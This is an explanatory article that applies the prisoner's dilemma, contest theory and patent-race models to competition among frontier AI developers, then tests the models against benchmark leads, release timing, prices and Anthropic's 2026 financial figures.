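# The prisoner's dilemma in AI racing: why matching rivals' speed can leave every developer no better off

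## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and how does it describe AI companies?

The prisoner's dilemma is the most famous example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would rather cooperate than have both defect. Writers on AI use the game to explain why companies might race when all of them would prefer a slower pace. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push AI companies to invest less in safety than they themselves would like. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon put two countries in a similar position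 as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do.

Two AI developers, A and B, are each preparing a new model. Each can keep to its normal release schedule or rush the model out, and must decide without knowing what the other will do. The table shows each developer's payoff, A's first, in arbitrary units of profit. The numbers are rounded results from a simple contest in which spending more raises the chance of winning a prize.

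| | B holds | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 45, 45 | 12, 58 |
| **A rushes** | 58, 12 | 25, 25 |

Suppose B holds. If A holds too, A earns 45. If A rushes, it takes business from B and earns 58, which is 13 more. If B rushes, A earns 12 by holding and 25 by rushing, again 13 more. So A should rush in either case, and so should B, whose payoffs are the same. They each earn 25 (the bottom right cell), although they would each have earned 45 if both had held (the top left cell).

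A developer that rushes raises its own payoff by 13 and lowers its rival's by 33, whatever the rival does. When both rush, each gains 13 and loses 33, so both end up 20 worse off than if neither had rushed. Neither can recover the 33 by changing its own choice, because that loss depends entirely on what the other does.

In the AI version of the game, holding is cooperating and rushing is defecting. Game theorists label each payoff with a letter. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects alone (58 here). R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate (45), and P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect (25). S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates alone (12). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

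A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose. Rushing is dominant here because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The only equilibrium here is for both developers to rush, since one that switched to holding would drop from 25 to 12. If both hold, either can go from 45 to 58 by rushing, and if only one holds, that developer can go from 12 to 25 by rushing. Both developers would prefer the outcome where both hold, which gives each of them 45 instead of 25.

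According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player has to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work. A need not distrust B, guess B's plans, or think B especially rational. The payoffs also need not be equal, so a giant and a start-up could face the same dilemma as long as each ranks the four outcomes in the same order. In a single round only that order matters, and 58 could be replaced by 46 or 5,800 without changing the result. The sizes of the payoffs matter when calculating how much the players lose or when the game is repeated. For example, two developers who took turns rushing would average 35 each, which is better than 25 but well short of 45.

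Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at RAND, devised the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later explained it to an audience of psychologists with a story about two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing, no matter what the other does. Many accounts, including that of Abraham and colleagues, also credit Tucker with the name, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces its first appearance in print to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

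### The same four payoffs in another order

If the players rank the outcomes differently, they are playing a different game, and their best choice may change. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientist Kenneth Oye used such rankings to explain why states sometimes cooperate without any authority above them. The games he describes apply fairly easily to AI developers. The next table assigns the same four numbers to the outcomes in five different ways.

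| Game | Rush alone (T) | Both hold (R) | Both rush (P) | Hold alone (S) | A developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 58 | 45 | 25 | 12 | Rush, whatever the rival does |
| Stag hunt | 45 | 58 | 25 | 12 | Do the same as the rival |
| Deadlock | 58 | 25 | 45 | 12 | Rush, whatever the rival does |
| Chicken | 58 | 45 | 12 | 25 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| Harmony | 25 | 58 | 12 | 45 | Hold, whatever the rival does |

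In the game called the stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their places. If one runs after a rabbit, that hunter eats a little and the others go hungry. AI companies in a stag hunt would each be glad to hold back if they trusted the others to do the same, and would rush only for fear of falling behind. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Someone who says "we have to hurry because they are hurrying" is, taken literally, describing a stag hunt, since in a prisoner's dilemma the company would hurry even if its rivals did not.

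However, trust among most of the companies may not be enough to prevent a race, because a single determined company can start one that its rival did not want. Suppose A has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and B has those of a stag hunt. A will rush whatever B does. If B knows this, it will rush too, and both will end up worse off than if both had held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this mixed case as a dilemma in its own right.

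In deadlock, the companies prefer racing to a joint slowdown, so they have nothing to negotiate about. This possibility usually gets too little attention. Oye repeats the advice of Harrison Wagner, another political scientist, to suspect deadlock first when seeing conflict, before asking why the parties missed some common interest. Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma look identical from outside because everybody rushes in both. They differ in whether the companies would really prefer that all of them hold back, and the main evidence for that is often what the companies say about themselves.

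In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* points out that its ranking of outcomes differs from that of the prisoner's dilemma only in the last two places. AI companies would be playing chicken if a race between two rushing developers were so ruinous that either would rather give way than join in, though each would much rather the other gave way. In the game of harmony, a company does best by holding even if its rivals rush, perhaps because customers pay well for a thoroughly tested product, so it needs no agreement with them.

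Switching the order of these outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game with no conflict (Bruns, 2018). With the original numbers, a fine of 14 for every rush would turn the dilemma directly into a game with no conflict. If its rival held, a company would then get 44 by rushing and 45 by holding. If its rival rushed, it would get 11 by rushing and 12 by holding. Researchers disagree about which of the five games AI companies are playing.

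### Who is racing, and what counts as speed

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. At the end of 2026 there were only a handful, though sources differ on which companies count. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a trade blog's summary of the vendors' own announcements, names three big American laboratories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three released flagship models between 9 and 18 November, as did Alibaba. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, adds Meta and counts 44 major models from the four American companies in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, sees a race between only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are level on model score.

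Some of the rival products are also close in price. The Japanese weekly digest FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the same price, $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. In the table, rushing can yield 58 only if customers are willing to switch. Equal prices remove one reason not to switch, though they do not prove that customers are willing to.

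The two-player prisoner's dilemma can extend to a larger group of developers under three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the theorist Per Molander. Every developer's payoff must rise with the number who hold back. Each must still do better by rushing, however many others hold back. And each additional developer that holds back must raise the group's total payoff.

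In the table, each company either rushes or doesn't, but real companies can speed up in several ways. They can release a system earlier, spend more on training, or shorten the testing. Spending more on training mostly means buying or renting more computing power. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, although part of that capacity will presumably serve customers rather than train models. Askell and colleagues list what careful development involves: testing a system for safety and security while building it, assessing its social effects before release, delaying release until the evidence is good enough, and being willing to abandon a project. All of this takes time that a hurried company could save.

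A company can do one of these things without the others. For example, it might double its training budget and still test its model for as long as before. Askell and colleagues count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and they stress that such companies can still compete in research. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, define an accelerated strategy as one that is faster and gives less priority to reducing risk. The word "race" therefore refers to quite different behaviour in different arguments.

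### Waste and shared danger

People who say that racing leaves everyone worse off may mean that it wastes resources or that it adds danger for everyone. They often conflate the two claims, but either could be true without the other.

The first table shows only waste. When both developers rush, their joint profit falls from 90 to 50, and the calculation includes no accidents. People outside the two companies need not suffer, and customers might get better models sooner. Askell and colleagues compare this to a price war, which hurts the companies but gives buyers lower prices. They also note that patent races encourage innovation even as they duplicate effort. Antitrust law exists partly to keep companies from avoiding this kind of competition. If waste were the only problem, shareholders would have more reason to complain than the public.

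Danger is different because much of it falls on people who had no say. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which threatened pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. They argue that if AI companies all cut back on safety, their positions in the race will be much the same as if all had been careful, but their systems will be riskier.

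The model by Abraham and colleagues isolates this second problem. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, the other receives a smaller payoff B, and if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. When both develop at the baseline pace, each has an even chance of coming first and expects (A + B)/2. When both accelerate, the chances are still even and each expects (A + B)/2 − c, so the whole loss from racing is c. If c were zero, mutual racing would be as good as mutual restraint, because acceleration in this model uses up no extra money. The table of the two developers, by contrast, includes wasted money but no added risk.

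A real race could easily have some of each. Suppose that a rush by either developer also brings an expected loss of 10 on both, say from an accident that discredits the whole industry. Both holding still gives 45 each. Rushing alone now gives 48, both rushing gives 15, and the developer that holds alone gets 2, since its own caution does not protect it from the other's accident. Rushing remains dominant, and the gap between what the two get and what they could have had widens from 20 to 30. (Once the shared loss exceeds 13, rushing against a developer that holds no longer pays, and the game becomes a stag hunt.)

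That calculation includes only harm to the developers themselves. Harm to everyone else is left out unless liability law, regulation, customers or the conscience of the people in charge makes the companies count it. The danger to the public could therefore be many times larger than 10 without changing the two companies' payoffs or their choice. The waste and the danger also have different remedies. A pact to spend less on training would recover some of the waste but might not make any model safer, and a rule that every model must pass the same tests could reduce the danger even if the spending continued.

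## Why can matching a rival's release cost money and change nothing?

Customers choose between two AI developers by comparing them, so if one developer spends more on its next model, some customers move to it. If both spend more and their models improve by the same amount, customers have no new reason to move, and both developers are left with higher costs. Economists call this kind of competition a contest, in which spending more raises a competitor's chance of winning a prize, but the money is spent whether or not it wins.

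The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above come from the best-known contest model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Two developers compete for a prize worth V. Each one's share of the prize equals its own spending divided by total spending, and its payoff is the value of that share minus its spending. The share can mean either a fraction of the prize or the probability of winning all of it, as Corchón explains in *The theory of contests*. For AI companies, V might be the profit available from customers in a year, before subtracting what the companies spend on new models.

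Suppose that V is 100, that holding means spending 5, and that rushing means spending 25.

| What a developer does | Its share | Value of the share | Spending | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds, and the rival holds | 50% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Rushes, and the rival holds | 83.3% | 83.3 | 25 | 58.3 |
| Holds, and the rival rushes | 16.7% | 16.7 | 5 | 11.7 |
| Rushes, and the rival rushes | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |

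The developers split the prize 50–50 whether both hold or both rush, but each pays 20 more when both rush.

A developer that rushes alone spends an extra 20 and takes 33.3 from its rival. The rival does better to spend 20 too and win the 33.3 back, but then each developer has the customers it started with and 20 less money. Corchón notes that equal contestants would all gain from a ban on the contest, because they "incur a positive cost simply to maintain the probability of obtaining the prize". His first example is two political parties buying advertisements, and the same reasoning applies to rival cigarette brands.

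### How much rivals spend when they can choose any amount

Real companies can spend any amount they like. If both developers spend 5 and one raises its spending to 6, its share rises from 50% to 54.5%. It gets back about 4.5 for the extra 1, so it has good reason to keep going. Against a rival that stays at 5, it does best by spending about 17, for a payoff of about 60. The rival's best response to 17 is about 24, and the first developer's best response to 24 is about 25. When both spend 25, spending one more unit brings in slightly less than 1, and cutting one unit loses slightly more than the 1 it saves, so 25 each is the Nash equilibrium.

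The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let X be the companies' total spending and s be one company's share of it. One more unit of spending buys V/X of the prize, but it also reduces the value of all existing spending, a fraction s of which is the company's own. The company therefore gains (1 − s)V/X from that unit. It stops adding spending when this gain equals the 1 it pays, so X = (1 − s)V. With n equal companies, s is 1/n. Each company then spends (n − 1)V/n² and keeps V/n² after subtracting its spending, which agrees with Corchón's formula.

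| Equal rivals | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize trying to win it, and five spend 80%, although each of the five spends less than each of the two. The total rises because each company ignores the harm its spending does to others. Each extra unit of spending makes all existing spending less valuable. A company with half the market has done half of that spending, so it bears half the loss, which discourages it from spending more. One of five equal companies bears only a fifth of the loss, and its rivals bear the rest. Economists call the loss of the prize's value through spending to win it "rent dissipation".

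A richer prize doesn't help companies keep a larger fraction of it. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes that in the Tullock contest, the fraction spent does not depend on the size of the prize. If the prize rose from 100 to 1,000, two equal developers would each spend 250 instead of 25. They would be richer than before, but would still spend half of the prize between them. The paper also describes a contest in which a fixed proportion of a large field wins a prize, chance affects the ranking, and costs rise with the square of effort. In that contest, the fraction spent rises with the prize.

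The result depends much more on how strongly customers react to differences in spending. The general form of Tullock's rule raises each company's spending to some power before working out the shares. With a power of 1, a company that spends twice as much as its only rival gets 67% of the prize. With a power of 2 it gets 80%, and with a power of one half it gets 59%. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula for what rivals keep after their spending. Two equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 would each keep 37.5 at a power of one half, 25 at 1, 12.5 at 1.5, and nothing at 2. Customers who switch to whichever model is slightly better would put AI companies near a power of 2, where they keep little or nothing. Customers who stay out of habit, or because their software works with one company's model, would put them near one half, where they keep more.

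The calculations so far assume that the companies choose their spending at the same moment. AI developers often release models one after another and can see what a rival has just done, but this doesn't help them much. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) reports that a Tullock contest between two players has the same result whether they move together or in turn. With more than two players, the first to move has an advantage, and it takes only a few players moving in turn for their combined spending to reach almost the full value of the prize.

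### Races to a discovery

The Tullock contest leaves out timing, but in research it matters when a discovery arrives as well as who makes it. Around 1980, several economists built models of firms racing for a patent. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms each pay a sum at the start. A larger sum gives a firm a greater chance of making the discovery in any given month, and the first firm to make it takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of having won by a certain date is its share of everyone's research effort, multiplied by the chance that anyone has succeeded by then. The first factor is Tullock's rule, with effort in place of spending. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, later worked out the connection between the two kinds of model.

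Loury found that as more firms join a research race, each invests less but the discovery comes sooner. For any given number of firms, each invests more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores how its own progress lowers the others' chances. Too many firms also enter. If research spending has increasing returns at first (doubling the budget more than doubles the chance of success), firms keep entering until expected profit falls to zero.

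Lee and Wilde's *Market structure and innovation* (1980) changed the model so that firms pay continuously until one of them makes the discovery, instead of paying everything at the start (Reinganum, *The Timing of Innovation*, 1989). This seems closer to how an AI company pays for staff and computing power. Doraszelski's *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2008) uses a similar set-up. In its numerical example, two firms race, the winner takes everything, and the discovery takes three years on average. If the firms had chosen their efforts jointly, each would have worked about half as hard, the discovery would have taken nearly six years, and the project would have been worth 13% more to the two of them.

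That 13% is small beside the two developers' example, where restraint by both raises their joint profit from 50 to 90. One reason is that extra effort in a patent race brings the prize sooner, which benefits the firms, whereas extra spending in the simple Tullock contest only shifts shares between competitors. People who apply the Tullock numbers to AI companies assume that faster research doesn't benefit the companies as a group, which is probably too pessimistic.

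The models also differ on whether a firm should speed up when its rival does. In Doraszelski's example it should. In Loury's model, firms in equilibrium cut back slightly when their rivals increase their effort. In the Tullock contest, a firm's best response rises until its rival is spending 25 and then falls, so a developer whose rival spends 64 should spend only 16. A company that says it must hurry because its rivals are hurrying might be right about its own best choice, but firms can overinvest even when none of them is copying the others' speed.

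A race that hurts the firms in it does not necessarily hurt the public. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that competition in research increases innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level". When nobody knows which approach will work, having several teams attempt the same thing raises the chance that one succeeds. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* treats some duplication as justified for this reason, but finds that competition can produce too much of it, and that an industry can do too much research even if each firm does too little. Doraszelski also cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations in which the median return was 56% for society and 25% for the firm. With returns that far apart, a race could be bad for shareholders and good for almost everyone else. None of these calculations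 includes possible harm from the invention itself.

### Which assumptions the waste depends on

The simple contest has a fixed prize, equal rivals, no leaks of know-how, and no advantage that carries over to the next round. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI companies. The waste can disappear completely if the prize isn't fixed or know-how leaks, but unequal rivals or an advantage that carries over usually only shrink the waste or move it to a different time.

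Better models might attract new customers, so that the companies' joint spending enlarges the market. Corchón's version of the contest allows for this by letting the prize grow with spending. Suppose each unit of spending adds 0.5 to the prize. Each developer then keeps 47.5 if both hold and 37.5 if both rush, so the dilemma is milder but still there. If they can choose any amount, however, each spends 50 and the prize grows to 150. Each gets 75 and keeps 25 after subtracting its spending, the same as if the market had not grown. As long as each unit of spending adds less than 1 to the prize, the companies spend the whole benefit of the growth on competing with each other.

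The result changes if each 1 of spending adds more than 1 to the prize. If it adds 1.2, both developers get 51 by holding and 55 by rushing, so they prefer to rush together, and the game is deadlock instead of a prisoner's dilemma. This is probably the best argument that AI companies are not wasting their money. But the prize here is profit before the cost of the race, so fast revenue growth may not be enough, because serving the extra customers also costs money. The prize would also have to keep growing by more than the added spending as spending rose. If the first billions pay for themselves and later ones don't, rivals will spend more than is best for them jointly, provided that part of the prize would have existed anyway.

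Suppose the rivals are unequal, and one developer needs 2.5 times as much money as the other to make the same progress. Under Corchón's formulas, each spends about 20, instead of the 25 that equal rivals would spend, and the more efficient one wins 71% of the prize of 100. After subtracting its spending, it keeps 51, slightly more than the 50 it would get from an even split with no spending. The weaker company keeps only 8. Once its advantage exceeds a factor of about 2.4, the stronger company has no reason to want the contest stopped if the alternative is an even split. A large enough disadvantage can also make a company give up. If two equal leaders are already competing, a third company whose progress costs at least twice as much does best by spending nothing.

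Suppose instead that one developer has an established reputation and would get 80% of customers when both spend the same amount. In equilibrium they each spend 16, and the split remains 80–20. Together they waste 32 instead of 50, but both would be better off if neither had spent anything. Matching can therefore be futile even between a giant and a much smaller company, and a company's large lead doesn't show that its spending produced it.

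A company that can quickly copy a rival's discovery loses less by coming second. Doraszelski considers the extreme case, where imitation is immediate and free, so both firms receive the full prize whoever makes the discovery. Each firm would then rather let the other do the work, so they lose by waiting instead of by racing. They do too little research, and the discovery takes almost seven years on average, when slightly under four would have been best for them.

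At some point between no leakage and complete leakage, the two tendencies cancel out. Doraszelski keeps the total prize the same and calculates that if the winner gets roughly two-thirds and the loser one-third, each firm chooses the effort that is best for both. Each then does 13% better than under winner-take-all. Leaks of know-how could therefore prevent overinvestment in principle, but nothing ensures that the right amount leaks. In AI, the result would also depend on how soon the second company can use what it has copied. If most of the profit has gone by then, the race remains close to winner-take-all.

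In the models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz, a firm's past research doesn't affect its present chance of making the discovery. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, this is why all the firms in those models compete hard until the end, since none can ever pull ahead. If progress accumulates instead, a follower may give up even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it has a way to jump ahead.

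*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which luck plays a part and the firms can see who is ahead. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Rasmusen also finds that the leader tries harder, although both firms try hardest when they are level. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

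A lasting lead therefore reduces spending once a developer has it. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that rivals competing over several rounds never spend the prize's full value in expectation, partly because of discouragement. But the prospect of a lasting lead makes the earlier rounds more valuable. If winning this year's round of the Tullock contest brought profits of 300 over several years instead of 100, two evenly matched developers would each spend 75 trying to win it. Much of the spending would happen sooner, while the companies were close together. If Parekh is right that Anthropic and OpenAI are level on model score, they are in the position where these models predict the greatest effort. Spending would fall only once one company had a clear lead, and customers might then face a monopoly.

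### When only relative position counts

Rivals in a Tullock contest want to be ahead only because it brings profit. Other rivals may care about being ahead for its own sake or for their security. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this with two competing economies. Each economy's payoff is its own AI capability minus a weight, ψ (psi), times the other's capability. If ψ is 1, only the gap between the two matters, so equal progress leaves both payoffs unchanged.

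The paper treats this as a prisoner's dilemma. A country that pauses to improve safety falls behind if the other continues, so each puts less work into alignment (keeping AI systems true to what people intend) than would be best for both. The paper extends the argument to AI laboratories that care mainly about their position relative to rivals. The argument depends on the assumption that alignment work slows the growth of capability.

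The payoff formula doesn't by itself produce a prisoner's dilemma, though. Suppose each of two rivals can raise its capability by 10 at a cost of 3, measured in the same units. Advancing raises a developer's own payoff by 7, whatever its rival does, and lowers the rival's payoff by 10ψ. If both advance, each therefore gains 7 − 10ψ. When ψ is above 0.7, this is negative, so both end up worse off than if neither had advanced, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each loses 3 when ψ is 1. When ψ is below 0.7, both gain and the game is deadlock. For example, each gains 2 when ψ is 0.5.

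Catalini and colleagues require only that ψ be greater than zero. When ψ is small, their dilemma must come from the danger of badly aligned AI, which the payoff formula leaves out. If the rivals counted that danger as a harm to themselves, the dividing line would be lower, because joint progress would be worth less to both.

People can agree that companies care about their rivals' progress and still disagree about whether joint progress makes those companies worse off. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that equal progress raises both firms' profits as long as no disaster occurs. For two companies selling AI models, the weight on a rival's progress should be high if each improvement mostly takes customers from the other company, and low if it mostly brings in people who were not buying before.

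## Do AI developers match one another without pulling ahead?

If the contest model fits AI developers, leads should be short, because rivals soon match whatever the leader spends. The ranking should change little, and spending should climb. Together the developers should also earn less than if they had all held back. Researchers can use published data to test the first three predictions, at least roughly. Nobody can observe the fourth directly, because the developers did not all hold back.

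### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). One benchmark could not cover several years, because early models fail almost all of a hard test and later ones pass almost all of an easy one. Epoch therefore estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, using the values that best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year.

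On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models then took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. In about half of those 17 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another, although The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes them all as the lead changing hands. A later edition of Epoch AI's data gives the release date and maker of each record-setting model, so readers can count the changes of company separately.

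| Company in the lead | From | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still leading in early August |

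OpenAI led for about four-fifths of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three stretches of six or seven months. A model lasts seven weeks at the top, but that figure is a misleading guide to how long a company stays there. Each time OpenAI lost the lead, it regained it within 12 weeks, and twice within about three weeks. Its rivals usually needed much longer.

The leads were often small, though. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the best rival model, xAI's Grok 4, was three points behind, or less than three months of progress at the recent rate. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was almost six points ahead of Anthropic's best model, or about five months of progress. Some changes of leader may not have been real. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. In one edition of the index, Claude Fable 5 came in just below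 GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, and in a later edition just above it. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new leader and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant ones. It has since moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

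The top companies stayed close for the rest of 2026. GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, held the top two places. Google led a separate index, from Artificial Analysis, for a while. Its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, one point more than Anthropic's best model and two more than OpenAI's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 then passed it with 65. But that lead depends on running Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, everyone is tied at 62, according to the blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

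Companies with nearly equal totals can still be good at different things. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest total but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and three other companies' models at office work. A customer who mainly wants help with programming has little reason to switch every time another company takes the overall lead. The companies therefore compete less directly than one would expect from their totals, and by the logic of the contest model this should also reduce the waste.

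Not every large company keeps up. Meta's best model was one point behind the leader in July 2024, almost 12 points behind in April 2025, and six behind in April 2026. Meta has plenty of money, so matching a rival evidently takes more than the willingness to spend.

Leading developers also have followers that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or eight points on Epoch's index. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, was three months. Gaining eight points would normally take nearly seven months, so the four-month lag probably reflects unusually fast progress among the top models that winter. Chinese models, many of them open-weight,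 have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

These lags limit what a lead is worth. A company that charges a high price for today's best model can expect a free alternative of similar quality within months. The company will be selling a better model by then, but it has to keep improving to keep charging a premium.

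### Did a rival make them hurry?

Short leads don't prove that developers speed up because of one another, since a company might simply release each model when it is ready. Releases that fall close together are weak evidence too, because chance could explain them. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both released leading models, and on 9 July OpenAI and Meta did the same. But the four big American companies released 44 major models between January and 18 November 2026, by Amar Ujala's count. If those releases had fallen on random weekdays, about three pairs of models from different companies would have come out on the same day.

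Better evidence comes from people who saw the decisions being made. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google, under pressure from OpenAI's ChatGPT, had launched its chatbot Bard even though employees who tested it had urged the company not to. According to the report, Google's head of AI governance had overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready, though she said the decision was not hers alone. Google called the launch an experiment.

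The Financial Times reported a similar case in April 2025. OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to check new models for safety, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true, since competition gives a company more reason to save time by automating tests. If the sources are right, this is the kind of shortcut that people worry racing will cause.

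In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had announced before R1 appeared that o3-mini was about two weeks away. His statement is good evidence that he wanted to release models faster, but not that any particular model came out early.

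GPT-5.2 is harder to classify. Google took the lead on Epoch's index with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Early in December, news organisations reported that Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for releasing the model that week. The 23 days between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were far too few to develop such a model from scratch, but enough to bring forward a launch or cut the last round of tests.

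In at least a few cases, a rival probably changed a developer's timing or care, but we can't tell from them how common this is. Companies seldom publish the launch dates they originally planned, and employees have more reason to contact a journalist about a rushed release than about an orderly one. There are also counterexamples. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon first to people defending computer systems, with wider access planned for later, and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Both companies gave up some immediate sales of a strong product.

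### What customers gained

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In April 2025 it released a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, at 10 cents and 40 cents. Epoch AI scores the small model at 131 and the original GPT-4 at 126. The margins of error overlap, but a customer content with the best model of 2023 could get something about as good two years later for less than a hundredth of the price.

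The best models also cost less per token than they used to. GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 and $40, is cheaper than GPT-4 was and scores at least about 40 points higher. But newer models often produce a lot of text while working through a problem, so a lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill, and price per task is a better guide. On the Artificial Analysis tests, Tom's Hardware puts Gemini 4 Carbon at $7.76 per task, against $12.99 for Claude Fable 5.1, which scored ten points lower. Some companies compete mainly with cheap models. In November 2026 Meta introduced Muse Ember, for repetitive work, at 10 cents per million input tokens, and Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu also released lower-cost models. OpenAI advertised its newest models with charts in which they match Anthropic's best scores for far less money, though Zvi points out that companies choose such charts to flatter their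 products.

Competition caused only part of the fall in prices. Better chips and more efficient models would have cut costs even for a monopolist, which would probably have passed on some of the saving. But a monopolist could have kept more of it, and would have had less reason to offer a cheap model that drew customers away from its own expensive one. At least some of what the developers lost by competing therefore went to their customers, and economists would not count that part as waste.

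The benefit is also smaller than the benchmark scores might suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

### What the race costs and what it earns

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, published in November 2026, contains the most detailed accounts from either of the two leading developers. The table combines figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, in billions of dollars. (American listing rules require audited accounts for full years but not for half-years.)

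| | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 4.59 | 16.29 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.3 | 7.3 | almost 9 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 8.06 | 0.69 |

Spending rose, as expected under the waste argument. Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, but its revenue grew 14-fold. Its computing spending fell from $1.59 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to about 55 cents in the first half of 2026, and it made a small operating profit in the second quarter.

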